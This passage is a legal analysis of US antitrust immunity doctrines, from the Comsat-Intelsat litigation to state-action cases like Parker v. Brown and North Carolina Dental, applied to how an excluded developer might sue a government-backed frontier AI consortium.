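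The three dissenters thought the majority had misapplied antitrust law to a heavily regulated natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. They would have left Otter Tail's refusals to the Federal Power Commission. An AI consortium could make a similar argument, but it would be harder to support while several companies were competing to train frontier models.

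Suppose the consortium ran a computing centre on federal land under a lease that barred it from renting spare capacity to other developers. If the consortium had asked for that clause to protect its own business, a federal official's signature on the lease would not make the clause lawful.

### An agency that ordered the refusal

Network Solutions fared better in a dispute over internet addresses. In the 1990s it was the only company that registered names ending in .com, .org or .net. It also kept the root zone file, the master list of where computers should look up each ending. It had won this work in a 1993 competition run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research.

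In late 1996 a competitor, Name.Space, began registering names under about 530 new endings, such as .forpresident. Most internet users could not reach these names because the root zone file did not include the endings. In March 1997 Name.Space asked Network Solutions to add the endings, and nine days later it sued.

Network Solutions' next steps helped it in court. It asked the body that coordinated internet addresses for instructions, and that body denied having any authority over the company. In June it asked the NSF for permission to accept applications for new endings. The NSF refused, told it not to add any while the government reviewed its policy, and repeated the instruction in August. In 1998 the Commerce Department published a policy against new endings while the system moved to private management. That October the department and the company amended their contract to require Network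 Solutions to request written direction from a Commerce official before making or rejecting any change to the file.

The trial judge treated Network Solutions as an instrument of the federal government that shared the government's immunity. The company won again in the Second Circuit's *Name.space, Inc. v. Network Solutions, Inc.* (2000), but on a narrower ground. The appeals court refused to base immunity on the company's status as a contractor, because it feared that such a broad rule would also excuse future anticompetitive conduct by Network Solutions or other private companies that helped run the system.

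The court looked instead at the refusal itself. Network Solutions' contract gave it no choice but to refuse. The government's instructions also cost it money, since it could not collect application fees for new endings. The refusal carried out a published federal policy. On those facts, the court held the company immune for refusing to add the endings, but took no position on the company's other past or future conduct. The same court had earlier protected Comsat for following federal instructions in its official role.

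For an AI consortium, the closest equivalent would be a written federal order not to give any outside developer access to a particular model. A contract that let the members refuse outsiders whenever they thought it necessary for national security would be different, because the members would be making the choice. Another appeals court raised this concern in 1999, also in a case about Network Solutions, when it pointed out that a contractor may be able to carry out its contract in several ways, only one of which harms competition.

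### When consent may be enough

The most favourable decision for a consortium concerns tax returns. In 1998 Congress set the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a goal of receiving at least 80% of returns electronically by 2007, and told it to work with private companies. In 2002 a consortium of tax software companies agreed with the IRS to offer free electronic filing to at least 60% of taxpayers, with no upper limit. A new agreement in 2005 limited the free service to the 70% of taxpayers with the lowest incomes, and barred any single company from offering it to more than half of all taxpayers.

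Taxpayers sued the companies, alleging that they had agreed to restrict the free service and that people paid more to file as a result. The trial judge found that the ceilings did restrict competition, but held that the companies were immune. The appeals court, the Third Circuit, agreed in *Byers v. Intuit, Inc* (2010). Under its test, the agency must be acting under a clearly defined policy or programme, and the private party must be acting at the agency's "direction or consent". The companies were immune even though preparing tax returns is ordinary private business.

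If consent is enough, almost any clause in a federal contract could qualify for immunity, because an agency consents to what it signs. The Third Circuit reconciled its test with *Otter Tail* by treating that decision as an exception, under which a company loses its immunity if it insisted on the restriction and the restriction hindered the government.

The taxpayers had evidence on both points. A report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration supported their account, and they alleged that participation in the free programme fell by 23% in the year after the 2005 agreement. But in its official reply to the report, the IRS had said that the programme had achieved its purpose. Its lawyer told the court that the agency itself chose the income limit, to keep the consortium viable. The court treated the agency's official position as conclusive and upheld the pretrial dismissal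 of the case.

This rule is very generous to defendants because its exception requires the agency to state officially that the exclusivity hindered it. An agency that sponsors an exclusive project is unlikely to say so. An excluded developer could therefore rarely use the exception, even if an independent audit found that the exclusivity had hindered the agency.

The developer could still argue that the court went further than it needed to, because the 2005 agreement expressly directed the companies to limit the free service and so the case did not depend on consent alone. The decision also binds only the federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. A developer with a choice of courts would sue elsewhere, for instance in California, where several of the likely defendants have their headquarters.

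The rule also makes the companies' protection depend on what the agency says when someone sues. In Otter Tail's case, the federal government was the plaintiff, so its objection was clear. A later administration that disliked the exclusive project might tell a court that the laboratories had forced the restriction on its predecessor. Existing cases do not settle how much weight a court should give that change of position.

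### A contract with a private overseer

Network Solutions' successor, VeriSign, had more difficulty over a later contract. By then the Commerce Department had handed coordination of internet names to a private nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). VeriSign's 2001 contract to run .com capped its price at $6 a year for each name and let ICANN invite competing bids when it expired. In 2006 ICANN and VeriSign agreed on a new contract without any bidding. It let VeriSign raise the price by 7% in four of the next six years, to as much as $7.86. It also renewed automatically unless a court or arbitrator found that VeriSign had breached it and VeriSign failed to fix the breach.

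A coalition that included website owners sued VeriSign, alleging that competitive bidding would have brought the price down to $3 or less. It also alleged that VeriSign had obtained the contract by pressing ICANN with lawsuits and hostile publicity, and then by agreeing to share its monopoly profits. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit allowed the .com claims to proceed under both sections of the Sherman Act in *Coalition for ICANN Transparency, Inc. v. VeriSign, Inc.* (2010). According to the coalition, two private bodies had agreed to avoid competition for the contract. Similar claims about .net failed as pleaded because VeriSign had won that contract in competitive bidding.

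The decision is only moderately encouraging for an excluded developer. The Commerce Department had allegedly approved the .com contract, and the Ninth Circuit expressly did not decide whether government supervision affected the claims. It also warned that the department's oversight might make harm to competition difficult to prove. But a plaintiff whose case survives to this stage can demand the defendants' internal documents, which may be the only way to learn who first proposed a restriction. The taxpayers in the IRS case never reached this stage.

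A government that wants to keep an AI project at arm's length might set up a similar nonprofit to choose the laboratory and agree on its prices. The laboratory would then be dealing with a private body, and federal approval of the result would protect it less than a federal order would. Open bidding for the development contract would help the laboratory. The Ninth Circuit said that the law does not require bidding before an exclusive contract, but that courts can consider its absence.

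### Stargate

The Stargate data-centre venture shows that a presidential endorsement would add little to a legal defence. President Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Those three companies and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, were the first investors. The technology partners included Microsoft and the chip designers Nvidia and Arm. The companies planned to spend $500 billion over four years on computing facilities for OpenAI in the United States, and Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the venture get electricity.

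The competition scholar Madhavi Singh argued in 2025 that the venture deserved antitrust scrutiny because it brought together current and potential competitors at several levels of the AI industry. For example, Microsoft and Oracle both rent out computing power, and Microsoft and OpenAI both sell AI products. Companies that profit from a shared venture have less reason to undercut each other. They may also learn each other's plans, or favour each other over outsiders who need chips and computing power. The relevant provisions are section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements, and section 7 of the Clayton Act, which covers acquisitions.

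The case for Stargate is that it adds computing power to a market that is short of it. Few companies could finance building on that scale alone. Among the main participants, SoftBank brought money, Oracle brought data-centre experience, and OpenAI brought demand. The announced terms did not stop them from building or buying elsewhere. Stargate also gave OpenAI an alternative to Microsoft, which had been its main supplier of computing power. Courts would normally judge such a venture under the rule of reason, under which an increase in output counts in its favour.

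Judging by the terms made public, Singh's concern about cooperation between rivals is a good reason to examine the contracts but does not show that the venture is unlawful. A developer would have a stronger case if it could show that one of the venture's partners had agreed to withhold chips or computing power from it.

If such an agreement were discovered, the White House announcement would not protect the partners. The government approved of the venture and offered to help, but it did not tell the companies whom to admit, what to charge or whom to refuse. That puts Stargate closer to the oil companies than to Network Solutions. A later federal order that Nvidia sell its best chips only to Stargate would change the position for those sales, but the partners would still decide what to charge for the resulting computing power.

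### Contract terms that protect or expose the members

A lawyer for either side would check the project's charter and contracts separately for each decision, because immunity for one decision does not extend to the others.

| Decision | Terms that help to protect the private members | Terms that leave them exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | A federal official decides each application under a published policy | The members vote, and an official may object |
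| Prices | The agency sets the price | The members choose the price, or agree on one below a federal cap |
| Refusing access to models or computing power | The agency orders the refusal in writing | The members may refuse when they think it necessary |
| Chips and other supplies | The agency orders suppliers to sell only to the project | The members negotiate exclusive deals, and the agency signs |
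| Choosing and keeping the laboratory | Open bidding, repeated when the contract ends | Private negotiation and automatic renewal |
| Origin of the restriction | An agency policy that came before the contract | A clause that the members demanded over the agency's objection |

Many excluded developers would care most about control over access, and the contract wording is likely to leave some refusals to the government and others to the members. For example, a contract might allow access only for customers that pass a federal security review. The government is responsible for the refusal if a developer fails the review, but if the members turn away a developer that passes, they have made their own choice and would have to defend it under ordinary antitrust law.

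A price cap sets a maximum price but does not order the members to charge it. If they agree among themselves to charge the maximum, the cap gives them little protection against a competition law challenge. They would be safer if the agency fixed the exact price, although they would then lose control over their revenue.

The protective terms are therefore burdensome for private investors, who would have to let officials choose their partners and customers. Sponsors may try to keep both commercial freedom and immunity by giving the members discretion and having an agency approve their decisions. That might work in the Third Circuit, where the agency's consent may be enough, but it would be a considerable risk elsewhere.

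The distinction can greatly change the damages. Suppose the hypothetical developer loses its whole yearly profit of $1 billion, half because of a federal ban on training and half because the members chose to deny it computing power that they were free to sell. The members would not be liable for the effects of the ban. If their refusal broke antitrust law, the developer could recover three times the other $500 million, or $1.5 billion, but it would have to prove how much of its loss came from each cause.

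## PanAmSat's suit against Comsat, the US member of a treaty monopoly

A treaty can protect a private company more broadly than a federal contract can. The best evidence comes from satellite communications, where the treaty organisation Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international links for more than a decade. In 1989 an American competitor, Pan American Satellite (PanAmSat), sued Comsat, the private company that represented the United States in Intelsat. PanAmSat alleged that Comsat had conspired with foreign telephone operators to keep it out of the market. PanAmSat lost after almost eight years, but by then it was already competing with Intelsat because the US government had changed its policy.

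PanAmSat sued Comsat rather than Intelsat itself, which had immunity from competition laws in many member countries, according to the OECD's *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996). In the *International Anti-Bribery and Fair Competition Act*, Congress later told the President to reduce the immunities of such organisations as far as US treaty obligations allowed.

### A private company with two roles

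Congress created Comsat through the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, when many people thought satellites were too risky for a private company to pursue alone. Comsat was a for-profit company. According to Forethought, telephone and telegraph companies held half its shares, the general public held the other half, and the President appointed three of its fifteen directors.

Intelsat began under interim agreements in 1964, and permanent ones took effect in 1973. Member governments sat in an Assembly of Parties, where the State Department represented the United States. The national signatories invested in the satellites, shared the profits and helped run the system. Most were state-controlled telephone monopolies, unlike Comsat, the American signatory.

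Comsat was also the only company that could buy Intelsat capacity directly and resell it in the United States, so American telephone companies and broadcasters had to buy it from Comsat. In this role Comsat was a common carrier, a regulated company that sells communications services to the public.

The State Department, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided how Comsat should vote inside Intelsat, according to *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. The FCC also regulated the prices Comsat charged its customers.

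The 1962 Act declared that Comsat's activities "shall be consistent with the Federal antitrust laws". But in 1976 the United States, as Intelsat's host country, signed a Headquarters Agreement that gave some people immunity from "suit and legal process" for their official acts. Paragraph 16 listed Intelsat's officers and employees and "the representatives of the Parties and of the Signatories". Neither text stated whether a competitor could sue Comsat itself for what it did inside Intelsat.

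### The economic-harm test

The Intelsat agreement was meant to create a single global system, but it allowed others. Under Article XIV(d), anyone who wanted to run a separate international system had to consult Intelsat's Board of Governors and its Assembly of Parties. Intelsat considered whether the new satellites would interfere with its own or cause it "significant economic harm". Purely domestic systems needed only a technical review by the Board.

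Under Article XIV(d), a company entering the market had to persuade Intelsat, the existing supplier, that it would not take too many customers from it. Those who judged the application had a stake in the outcome, because the signatories on the Board shared Intelsat's profits and many governments in the Assembly owned their national signatory. Applicants also had to submit information about their business plans. Satellite companies told GAO that this information was sensitive, but Comsat denied that it would help Intelsat compete.

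Intelsat's members had a public reason for the test. Intelsat had a duty to serve all areas of the world and charged the same rates everywhere. Its members feared that competing systems would destroy the network, which would hurt less developed regions most. The concern was reasonable, but a charge on new competitors to fund unprofitable routes would have addressed it without letting Intelsat judge its own competitors.

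A company that passed the test still needed landing rights, meaning each country's permission to deliver a signal there. According to FCC data cited by GAO, 71% of Intelsat's signatories were also the regulators who decided on landing rights in their own countries. Intelsat's approval was therefore of little use if the national telephone operator, which owned part of Intelsat, refused to let the signal in.

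### The signatories' resolutions

In 1983 PanAmSat and several other American companies began asking the FCC for permission to compete with Intelsat. Intelsat's signatories responded in April 1984 by unanimously resolving not to enter into arrangements that might lead to separate systems carrying traffic to or from their countries. They reaffirmed the resolution in April 1985 and April 1986. Judge John Keenan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described this response in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications v. Comsat Corp* (1996). Alpha Lyracom did business as PanAmSat.

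Comsat voted for the 1984 resolution, but at the same meeting it presented a statement of the US position in favour of separate systems, on the State Department's instructions. Comsat's president told Congress that summer that the resolution showed its foreign partners' frustration and was not a decision to boycott anyone. But if competing companies had signed the same text outside a treaty organisation, an antitrust plaintiff would have treated it as written proof of an agreement to exclude newcomers.

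PanAmSat entered the market despite the resolutions. The FCC gave it final approval in 1987, and it launched its first satellite in 1988. After consultations, Intelsat approved PanAmSat's services to the United Kingdom, Germany, Ireland and several countries in Central and South America. PanAmSat already had a business when it sued in July 1989, but it said that Comsat and the foreign operators were still obstructing it.

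PanAmSat sued under sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act. Many of its allegations concerned Comsat's conduct within Intelsat, such as supporting the resolutions and delaying consultations. Others concerned ordinary commercial behaviour. PanAmSat alleged that Comsat had formed joint ventures with South American operators, refused to do business with PanAmSat, and told potential customers that PanAmSat would not get its capacity or approvals in time.

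### Immunity for the signatory

Judge Keenan dismissed the case in September 1990 without deciding whether Comsat had broken antitrust law. He held that the Headquarters Agreement protected Comsat and, alternatively, that the case could not go ahead without Intelsat, its member countries and their signatories as parties.

PanAmSat appealed with a good argument from the wording of paragraph 16, which protected the representatives of signatories but did not mention the signatories themselves. The paragraphs around it also seemed to be about individuals. In *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corporation* (1991), the Second Circuit conceded that this argument had some force but ruled for Comsat on the point.

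The court relied partly on the main Intelsat agreement, which required the United States to give appropriate immunities to "Signatories". On PanAmSat's reading, the member governments, Intelsat and the individual delegates would all be immune, but a private signatory like Comsat would not be. The court saw no sign that anyone had wanted that result. It also thought Comsat fitted the phrase "representatives of the Parties", since it represented the United States. PanAmSat had repeatedly called Comsat the US representative in its complaint.

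The court's other reason concerned what Congress intended. Congress had created Comsat to share in a monopoly, and membership of Intelsat required Comsat to help decide how much competition to allow. The Second Circuit concluded that Congress could not have meant to expose Comsat to antitrust damages for doing this job under government direction. It compared Comsat with private companies that act at the direction of a US state, citing the Supreme Court's *Southern Motor Carriers* decision.

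This reasoning is convincing for votes that the government directed, but less so for the 1984 resolution, since Comsat voted for a text at odds with the policy it presented for the State Department. But the immunity depended on Comsat's role, so PanAmSat could not have defeated it by showing that no official had ordered the vote. Comsat's protection was broader than the protection the same court later gave Network Solutions for a single refusal, because it rested on an international agreement that gave a class of people immunity for all their official acts.

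### The antitrust consistency clause

PanAmSat also relied on the clause in the 1962 Act that required Comsat's activities to be consistent with antitrust law. The Second Circuit held that the clause covered Comsat only when it acted as a common carrier. The clause ended a sentence about fair access to the satellite system, competition in supplying equipment, and competition in services to the public. Nothing in that sentence concerned decisions inside an international organisation.

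The Act's history supported the court's reading. Once lawmakers had decided to create a private monopoly, their main antitrust concern was that the telephone companies would use their shares in Comsat against competitors. A Justice Department official had also told Congress that Comsat would not violate the Sherman Act merely by doing what the new law permitted.

Still, the clause referred to "the activities of the corporation" without limiting them to one role, and a court that read it more literally might have ruled the other way. A general promise that an AI project will obey antitrust law might not protect an excluded developer, because a court could read it as covering the sale of AI services but not the decision about who may train frontier models.

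### The rewritten complaint

The Second Circuit nevertheless sent the case back so that PanAmSat could rewrite its complaint around a few allegations that seemed to concern Comsat as a common carrier. PanAmSat had to identify specific conduct by Comsat in that role, and the court warned it not to relabel its old claims. The court said it did not matter whether Comsat had acted alone or with others, since it could do either as a signatory.

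PanAmSat's new complaint, filed in November 1991, no longer called the foreign telephone operators Intelsat signatories and stated repeatedly that Comsat had acted outside its signatory role. Comsat asked Judge Keenan to dismiss the case again. He refused in 1993 because at that stage he had to accept PanAmSat's description of the conduct and could not examine the evidence.

PanAmSat alleged that Comsat had conspired with operators in fifteen countries, but it initially sued only Comsat. It later tried to add seventeen foreign companies as defendants. The judge refused in June 1994, partly because the two sides had already gathered much of their evidence and new defendants would cause delay. He also thought adding the foreign companies would conflict with earlier rulings in the case.

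By the end, lawyers had questioned more than 35 current and former Comsat employees and five outside witnesses. The two sides produced over 330,000 pages of documents, and nineteen other organisations supplied at least 57,000 more. The hypothetical developer, which makes $1 billion a year in profit, could pay for litigation on this scale, but a start-up would struggle to.

### Evidence that PanAmSat could not use

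The court did not let PanAmSat question anyone about its best evidence, the resolutions, or about what Comsat and the foreign operators had done to carry them out. PanAmSat had wanted to ask Richard Colino, who worked for Comsat in the 1970s and was Intelsat's director general from 1983 to 1986, when the signatories passed the resolutions. The court did allow questions about Comsat's business as a common carrier. Comsat could also withhold documents about meetings in which it allegedly urged foreign operators to follow the resolution.

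PanAmSat argued that it wanted the evidence only to show why Comsat had acted as it did in the market. Courts had sometimes admitted evidence of protected conduct for that purpose in cases under the Noerr-Pennington rule, which protects lobbying. Judge Keenan replied that those cases involved immunity from antitrust liability, while Intelsat signatories had immunity from "suit and legal process". That wider immunity meant PanAmSat could not use Comsat's conduct as a signatory even to prove a separate conspiracy.

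PanAmSat objected that this turned the organisation into a duck blind, where companies could hide while plotting illegal conduct. The judge answered that the immunity applied to antitrust suits and not to criminal prosecution, and gave arson and murder as examples of crimes that would call for a different inquiry. He did not say whether prosecutors could use signatory meetings as evidence of a criminal antitrust conspiracy. The objection is still a good one for private plaintiffs, because companies usually make anticompetitive agreements in meetings.

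### Why the remaining claim failed

Comsat then asked for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. To defeat the motion, PanAmSat needed evidence that Comsat had joined a conspiracy outside its role as a signatory. Under Supreme Court precedent, that evidence had to tend to exclude the possibility that the alleged conspirators had acted independently.

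PanAmSat had no document recording such an agreement, so it asked the court to infer that one existed. Its main argument was that foreign operators had followed a pattern of refusing it landing rights. It also cited frequent contacts between Comsat and the operators, and conduct that it said went against their own economic interests. It pointed as well to Comsat's refusal to buy PanAmSat's satellite capacity, and to ventures that Comsat had formed in Europe and Latin America, allegedly to block PanAmSat.

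Judge Keenan granted summary judgment in September 1996. He found that PanAmSat had not substantiated the pattern of refusals, and that the additional evidence did not make up for this. He also found too little evidence that Comsat's other acts, such as the joint ventures, violated the Sherman Act on their own.

The structure of the market made the claim even harder to prove. A national operator that owned part of Intelsat had its own financial reason to turn PanAmSat away, whether or not Comsat had asked it to. In some countries, telecommunications regulation prevented anyone from getting landing rights. The fifteen refusals could therefore have been independent decisions. The resolutions might have shown otherwise, because they recorded a common commitment, but PanAmSat could not use them.

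PanAmSat appealed only on whether it could use and investigate the resolutions, and did not challenge the finding that its other evidence was too weak. The Second Circuit affirmed in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Comsat Corporation* (1997), a short opinion that adopted Judge Keenan's reasons. So no court decided whether the signatories' resolutions were an illegal boycott.

### How the market opened

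President Reagan made the decisive change in November 1984, when he declared that separate international satellite systems were in the national interest. Congress endorsed the policy the following year. The FCC could then license Intelsat's competitors, though each needed a foreign government's approval and had to complete the Article XIV(d) consultation.

The administration also barred the new companies from connecting to public telephone networks, so that they would not cause Intelsat significant economic harm. An FCC official told GAO that Intelsat would not have approved them otherwise. The ban closed off the largest part of the market. According to OECD figures, Intelsat earned about half of its revenue from public telephone and similar services in 1994. PanAmSat earned 61% of its revenue from broadcasting and only 4% from long-distance telephony.

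Intelsat gradually relaxed the economic-harm test, first by automatically clearing systems below a certain size. A State Department official attributed the changes to American pressure. The FCC eased its own restrictions as Intelsat relaxed the test, and planned to remove the last of them by January 1997. Much of the competition in telephony came from undersea fibre-optic cables, which Intelsat could not keep out. These cables served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996.

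This policy produced limited competition. Eight companies had originally applied, but only three separate systems survived in 1998. PanAmSat was the largest, with five satellites. A U.S. House committee complained that year that Intelsat's immunities had made it difficult, if not impossible, for competitors to get legal redress. It concluded that the government's only significant leverage was its power to restrict Intelsat's access to American customers.

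Congress used that leverage in the *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act (ORBIT Act)* (2000). The Act called for Intelsat's privatisation by April 2001. Until then Intelsat could not offer certain new services, such as direct-to-home satellite television. If it privatised in a way that harmed competition in the United States, the FCC had to restrict what it could sell there. The Act also let American customers immediately start buying from Intelsat without going through Comsat.

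Intelsat transferred its assets to a private successor in July 2001, although GAO had thought in 1996 that full privatisation was unlikely because too few members supported it. The American threat probably made a difference, but it was not the only cause. Forethought emphasises that competition had forced down Intelsat's prices and that the end of the Cold War had reduced its political value to the United States. PanAmSat's lawsuit had no comparable effect on the market, although Congress changed the rule that had defeated the suit.

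Provisions now in *Title 47* of the U.S. Code removed Comsat's immunity as a signatory for anything it did after 17 March 2000, unless it was carrying out a specific, written instruction from the US government. The change came too late for PanAmSat, and it would not help an excluded AI developer, because it applies only to Comsat and its successors. The general clause on consistency with antitrust law stopped having effect in 2005 (U.S. Code, 2011).

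### Drafting lessons for a claimant

An excluded developer should base its complaint on what the defendant did in the market, citing dates, customers and contracts. If a private US signatory of an AI project voted to refuse the developer permission for a training run, the vote would be immune under the reasoning in PanAmSat's case, provided the treaty had similar wording. But if the same company sold the project's models in the United States and offered customers a discount for dropping the developer, it would be acting as a seller, and the developer could sue over the discount.

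The developer would also need evidence from outside the organisation's meetings, such as customers' emails, sales presentations and testimony from former sales staff. It should assume it will never see the minutes. If it believes foreign companies joined the scheme, it should consider suing them at the start, although they may have immunities of their own.

The hypothetical developer should calculate its loss separately for each act, because without separate figures it might recover nothing. PanAmSat had not done this, because it regarded the boycott as the real cause of its injury and the other acts as incidental. Comsat argued that this showed there was only one claim. If the developer lost $700 million because of an immune vote and $300 million because of the discounts, it could recover at most $900 million, three times its loss from the discounts.

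Immunity would also depend on the defendant's role in the project. Under Forethought's plan, the laboratory that built the models would be a contractor, and working for the organisation would not by itself make it a government's representative. Unless the treaty gave contractors immunity, the laboratory would have to rely on the narrower protection for acts that the government ordered.

The developer's best opportunity would come before the treaty takes effect, when it could ask Congress to decide which of the project's activities antitrust law covers. PanAmSat learned only after two years in court that Comsat's apparent promise to obey antitrust law did not apply to Comsat's votes in Intelsat.

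### Drafting lessons for the founders

Founders who want a private signatory to be immune should name it in the text. Comsat won on this point, but only after an appeal over a clause that mentioned signatories' representatives but not the signatories themselves. The founders should also decide whether they want immunity only from liability or also from legal process. Immunity from legal process protects secret discussions about dangerous models, but it could also hide a commercial agreement that the sponsoring governments never approved.

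The rule Congress adopted in 2000 is a better model than the Headquarters Agreement's. It protects a company when it follows a specific, written government instruction, but leaves it responsible for its own choices. A signatory in an AI project could ask for an instruction before each sensitive vote. This would take time, and officials might dislike signing a refusal, but an excluded developer would at least know whether the government or the signatory had made the decision.

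The 2000 law also limited Comsat's share of any judgment to its percentage of Intelsat. Under the same rule, a private US signatory with the 52% stake that Forethought's plan gives the United States would owe $1.56 billion of a $3 billion award to the developer. The developer would have to recover the other $1.44 billion from the remaining members, and might fail if they were immune. Such a cap would help founders attract private investors, but it would leave the developer undercompensated.

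The entry test needs the most care. The approval rule in Forethought's draft treaty depends on what a model is learning, not on lost sales, so it is closer to Intelsat's technical review than to its economic one. The founders could keep it that way by ruling out lost revenue as a ground for refusal. They could also require decisions to be made by a set deadline, by people with no financial interest in the project. Otherwise the project's owners could delay a competitor indefinitely and claim safety as the reason.

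## Suing over a monopoly granted by a US state

In protecting Comsat, the Second Circuit compared it with private companies that act at a US state's direction. Those companies can claim state-action immunity, the rule that federal antitrust law does not apply to restraints that a state imposes as sovereign. A developer that sued would face this defence if a state legislature had given one consortium the sole right to train frontier models in that state, or the sole use of a large public computing centre.

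### California's raisin programme

In 1940 one district of California grew almost all the raisins eaten in the United States and nearly half the world crop. Under a state marketing programme, a grower could sell only 30% of his standard raisins through ordinary channels. The rest went into pools that a committee controlled, and selling outside the programme was a crime. Growers had to approve it in a vote, but a state commission adopted it after public hearings.

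The price growers received rose from $45 a ton to at least $55 as soon as the programme took effect. Between 90% and 95% of California's raisins left the state, so most of the people who paid the higher price had no vote in California.

Porter Brown, who grew and packed raisins, sued to stop state officials from enforcing the programme against him. He won at trial but lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Parker v. Brown* (1943). The Court assumed that private growers who agreed on the same scheme would have broken the Sherman Act. But the state had imposed this scheme, and the Court found nothing in the Act's wording or history to suggest that Congress had meant to restrain state officials carrying out their legislature's instructions. The federal government's lawyers told the Court that the programme was unlawful, although its Department of Agriculture had helped to draft it.

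The Court added that a state cannot give private firms immunity simply by authorising them to violate the Sherman Act or by declaring their conduct lawful. Most later cases are about what more a state must do to give them immunity.

Brown also argued that the programme interfered with commerce between the states, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. The Court disagreed, because it saw raisin marketing as a local problem and because federal farm policy encouraged such programmes. A state that reserved frontier training for one consortium would have trouble relying on either reason, since the models would serve customers across the country and Congress has no policy of encouraging state AI monopolies. An excluded developer should therefore add a constitutional claim to its antitrust claim.

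### Only states have this immunity

State-action immunity protects the states' power to govern their own economies, so it does not help a national project. In a 1985 case about trucking rates, the Supreme Court noted that federal programmes instead fall under the rules on implied repeal, and that Congress can correct a court's mistake in applying those rules. A national consortium would need an exemption from Congress, a treaty immunity or the narrower protection for conduct that the federal government ordered. A friendly state's statute might cover the consortium's conduct in that state, but probably not in the other 49.

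### The two conditions

California also had a law under which wine producers filed the prices that wholesalers had to charge shops. A wholesaler that sold for less could lose its licence. State officials neither set the prices nor checked whether they were reasonable. Midcal Aluminum challenged the system after the state accused it of selling 27 cases of wine below the price the Gallo winery had filed.

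In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980), a wine wholesaler successfully challenged California's wine-pricing system under federal antitrust law. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a restraint is immune only if the state has a clear policy of allowing it and actively supervises the conduct. California's policy was clear, but the state did not supervise the prices that producers set. The Court refused to let the state cast a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price fixing.

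In a footnote, the Court contrasted this system with complete state control of liquor distribution, which would be immune. On that reasoning, a state could own a frontier laboratory and ban all others by statute without violating federal antitrust law.

Later cases settled most of the questions about who has to meet each condition:

| Who restrained competition | Clear state policy | Active supervision |
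|---|---|---|
| The state legislature, or the state supreme court when it makes rules | Automatically immune | Automatically immune |
| A city or other local government | Required | Not required |
| An ordinary state agency | Required | Probably not required |
| A state board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates | Required | Required |
| A private company | Required | Required |

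### How clear the policy must be

Trucking companies in four southern states used to agree on rates through associations and submit them jointly to state commissions, which could reject the rates. No state required this, and any company could propose its own rate. The Justice Department sued the associations and won in the lower courts, which held that only conduct compelled by a state could be immune.

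The U.S. Supreme Court's *Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference, Inc. v. United States* (1985) reversed that ruling. It held that permission is enough if the state's policy is clear. The government had conceded that the commissions supervised the rates. Three of the states had statutes that expressly allowed joint proposals. Mississippi's statute only required its commission to set "just and reasonable" rates, but this showed that the legislature wanted regulation in place of price competition. The commissions could not have created the immunity themselves, because the policy had to come from the state as sovereign, for example through its legislature.

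Two dissenting justices thought the states merely tolerated price fixing. They would have allowed immunity only where state law compelled the price fixing, since only then would companies face conflicting duties. The majority answered that this rule would push states to require restraints they would otherwise only permit. That reason is sound, but the decision leaves private firms with more freedom under a state programme than they usually have under a federal contract.

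On the same day, the Court decided a case that resembles a dispute over public computing. The city of Eau Claire, Wisconsin, had the only sewage treatment plant available to four neighbouring towns, built partly with federal money. The city refused to treat the towns' sewage, but it served areas whose residents voted to join the city and use its sewers. The towns, which wanted to run their own sewers, alleged that the city was using its monopoly over sewage treatment to gain a monopoly over sewer service.

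The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the city in *Town of Hallie v. City of Eau Claire* (1985). Wisconsin law let cities decide which areas to serve, and harm to competition was a foreseeable result of that power, so the legislature did not have to mention it. A state that let a computing centre choose its users could make the same argument, even if the centre served only developers that agreed to join its consortium.

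The Court was stricter in 2013. A public hospital authority in Albany, Georgia, owned one hospital and wanted to buy another. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that the purchase would have given it 86% of the local market for acute hospital care paid for by commercial health plans. Georgia law let hospital authorities acquire and lease property. According to Justia's summary of *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Phoebe Putney Health Sys., Inc* (2013), the Court found that these powers only matched those that states routinely give private corporations. The Court did not consider it enough that legislators could have anticipated an anticompetitive purchase.

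The two decisions are compatible. Refusing service outside a boundary nearly always shuts somebody out, whereas a hospital authority can buy and lease property for years without reducing competition. So a statute that only lets an AI consortium sign contracts and manage computers would not show a clear policy, but one that lets it decide which developers to serve probably would.

The Georgia victory came too late to undo the purchase, which closed during the appeal. The FTC settled in 2015 and left the hospitals merged because Georgia's hospital licensing rules prevented a separation. A developer that objects to a state consortium should ask for an injunction before the consortium signs its contracts.

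### Who needs supervision

North Carolina regulates dentistry through a state board with eight members. Six must be practising dentists, elected by other dentists. Dentists in the state earned substantial fees from whitening teeth. By 2003 other businesses were offering the service for less, and dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 official letters telling those businesses to stop, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It also urged shopping malls to consider expelling them. The businesses stopped offering the service.

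State law did not say whether teeth whitening counted as dentistry. The board could have gone to court or proposed a rule, which an independent commission would have reviewed. It sent letters instead, which avoided review by any official who might have disagreed. The FTC brought a case in 2010 and rejected the board's safety argument, citing evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe.

The board replied that it was a state agency and needed no supervision. Six justices disagreed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). They relied on the risk that people who work in a market would confuse their own interests with the state's, not on the state's label for the board. If such people hold a controlling number of a board's seats, the state must supervise it. Cities are exempt from this requirement because they answer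 to voters and govern many different activities, so they have less reason to protect one trade.

Justice Alito argued in dissent that the board was a state agency and that this should have ended the case. He also objected that the majority had not explained how many members make a "controlling number" or who counts as an active participant in a market. The objection is fair and would matter for AI, because it is unclear whether a professor who advises a laboratory one day a week, or a director who holds shares in several laboratories, would count.

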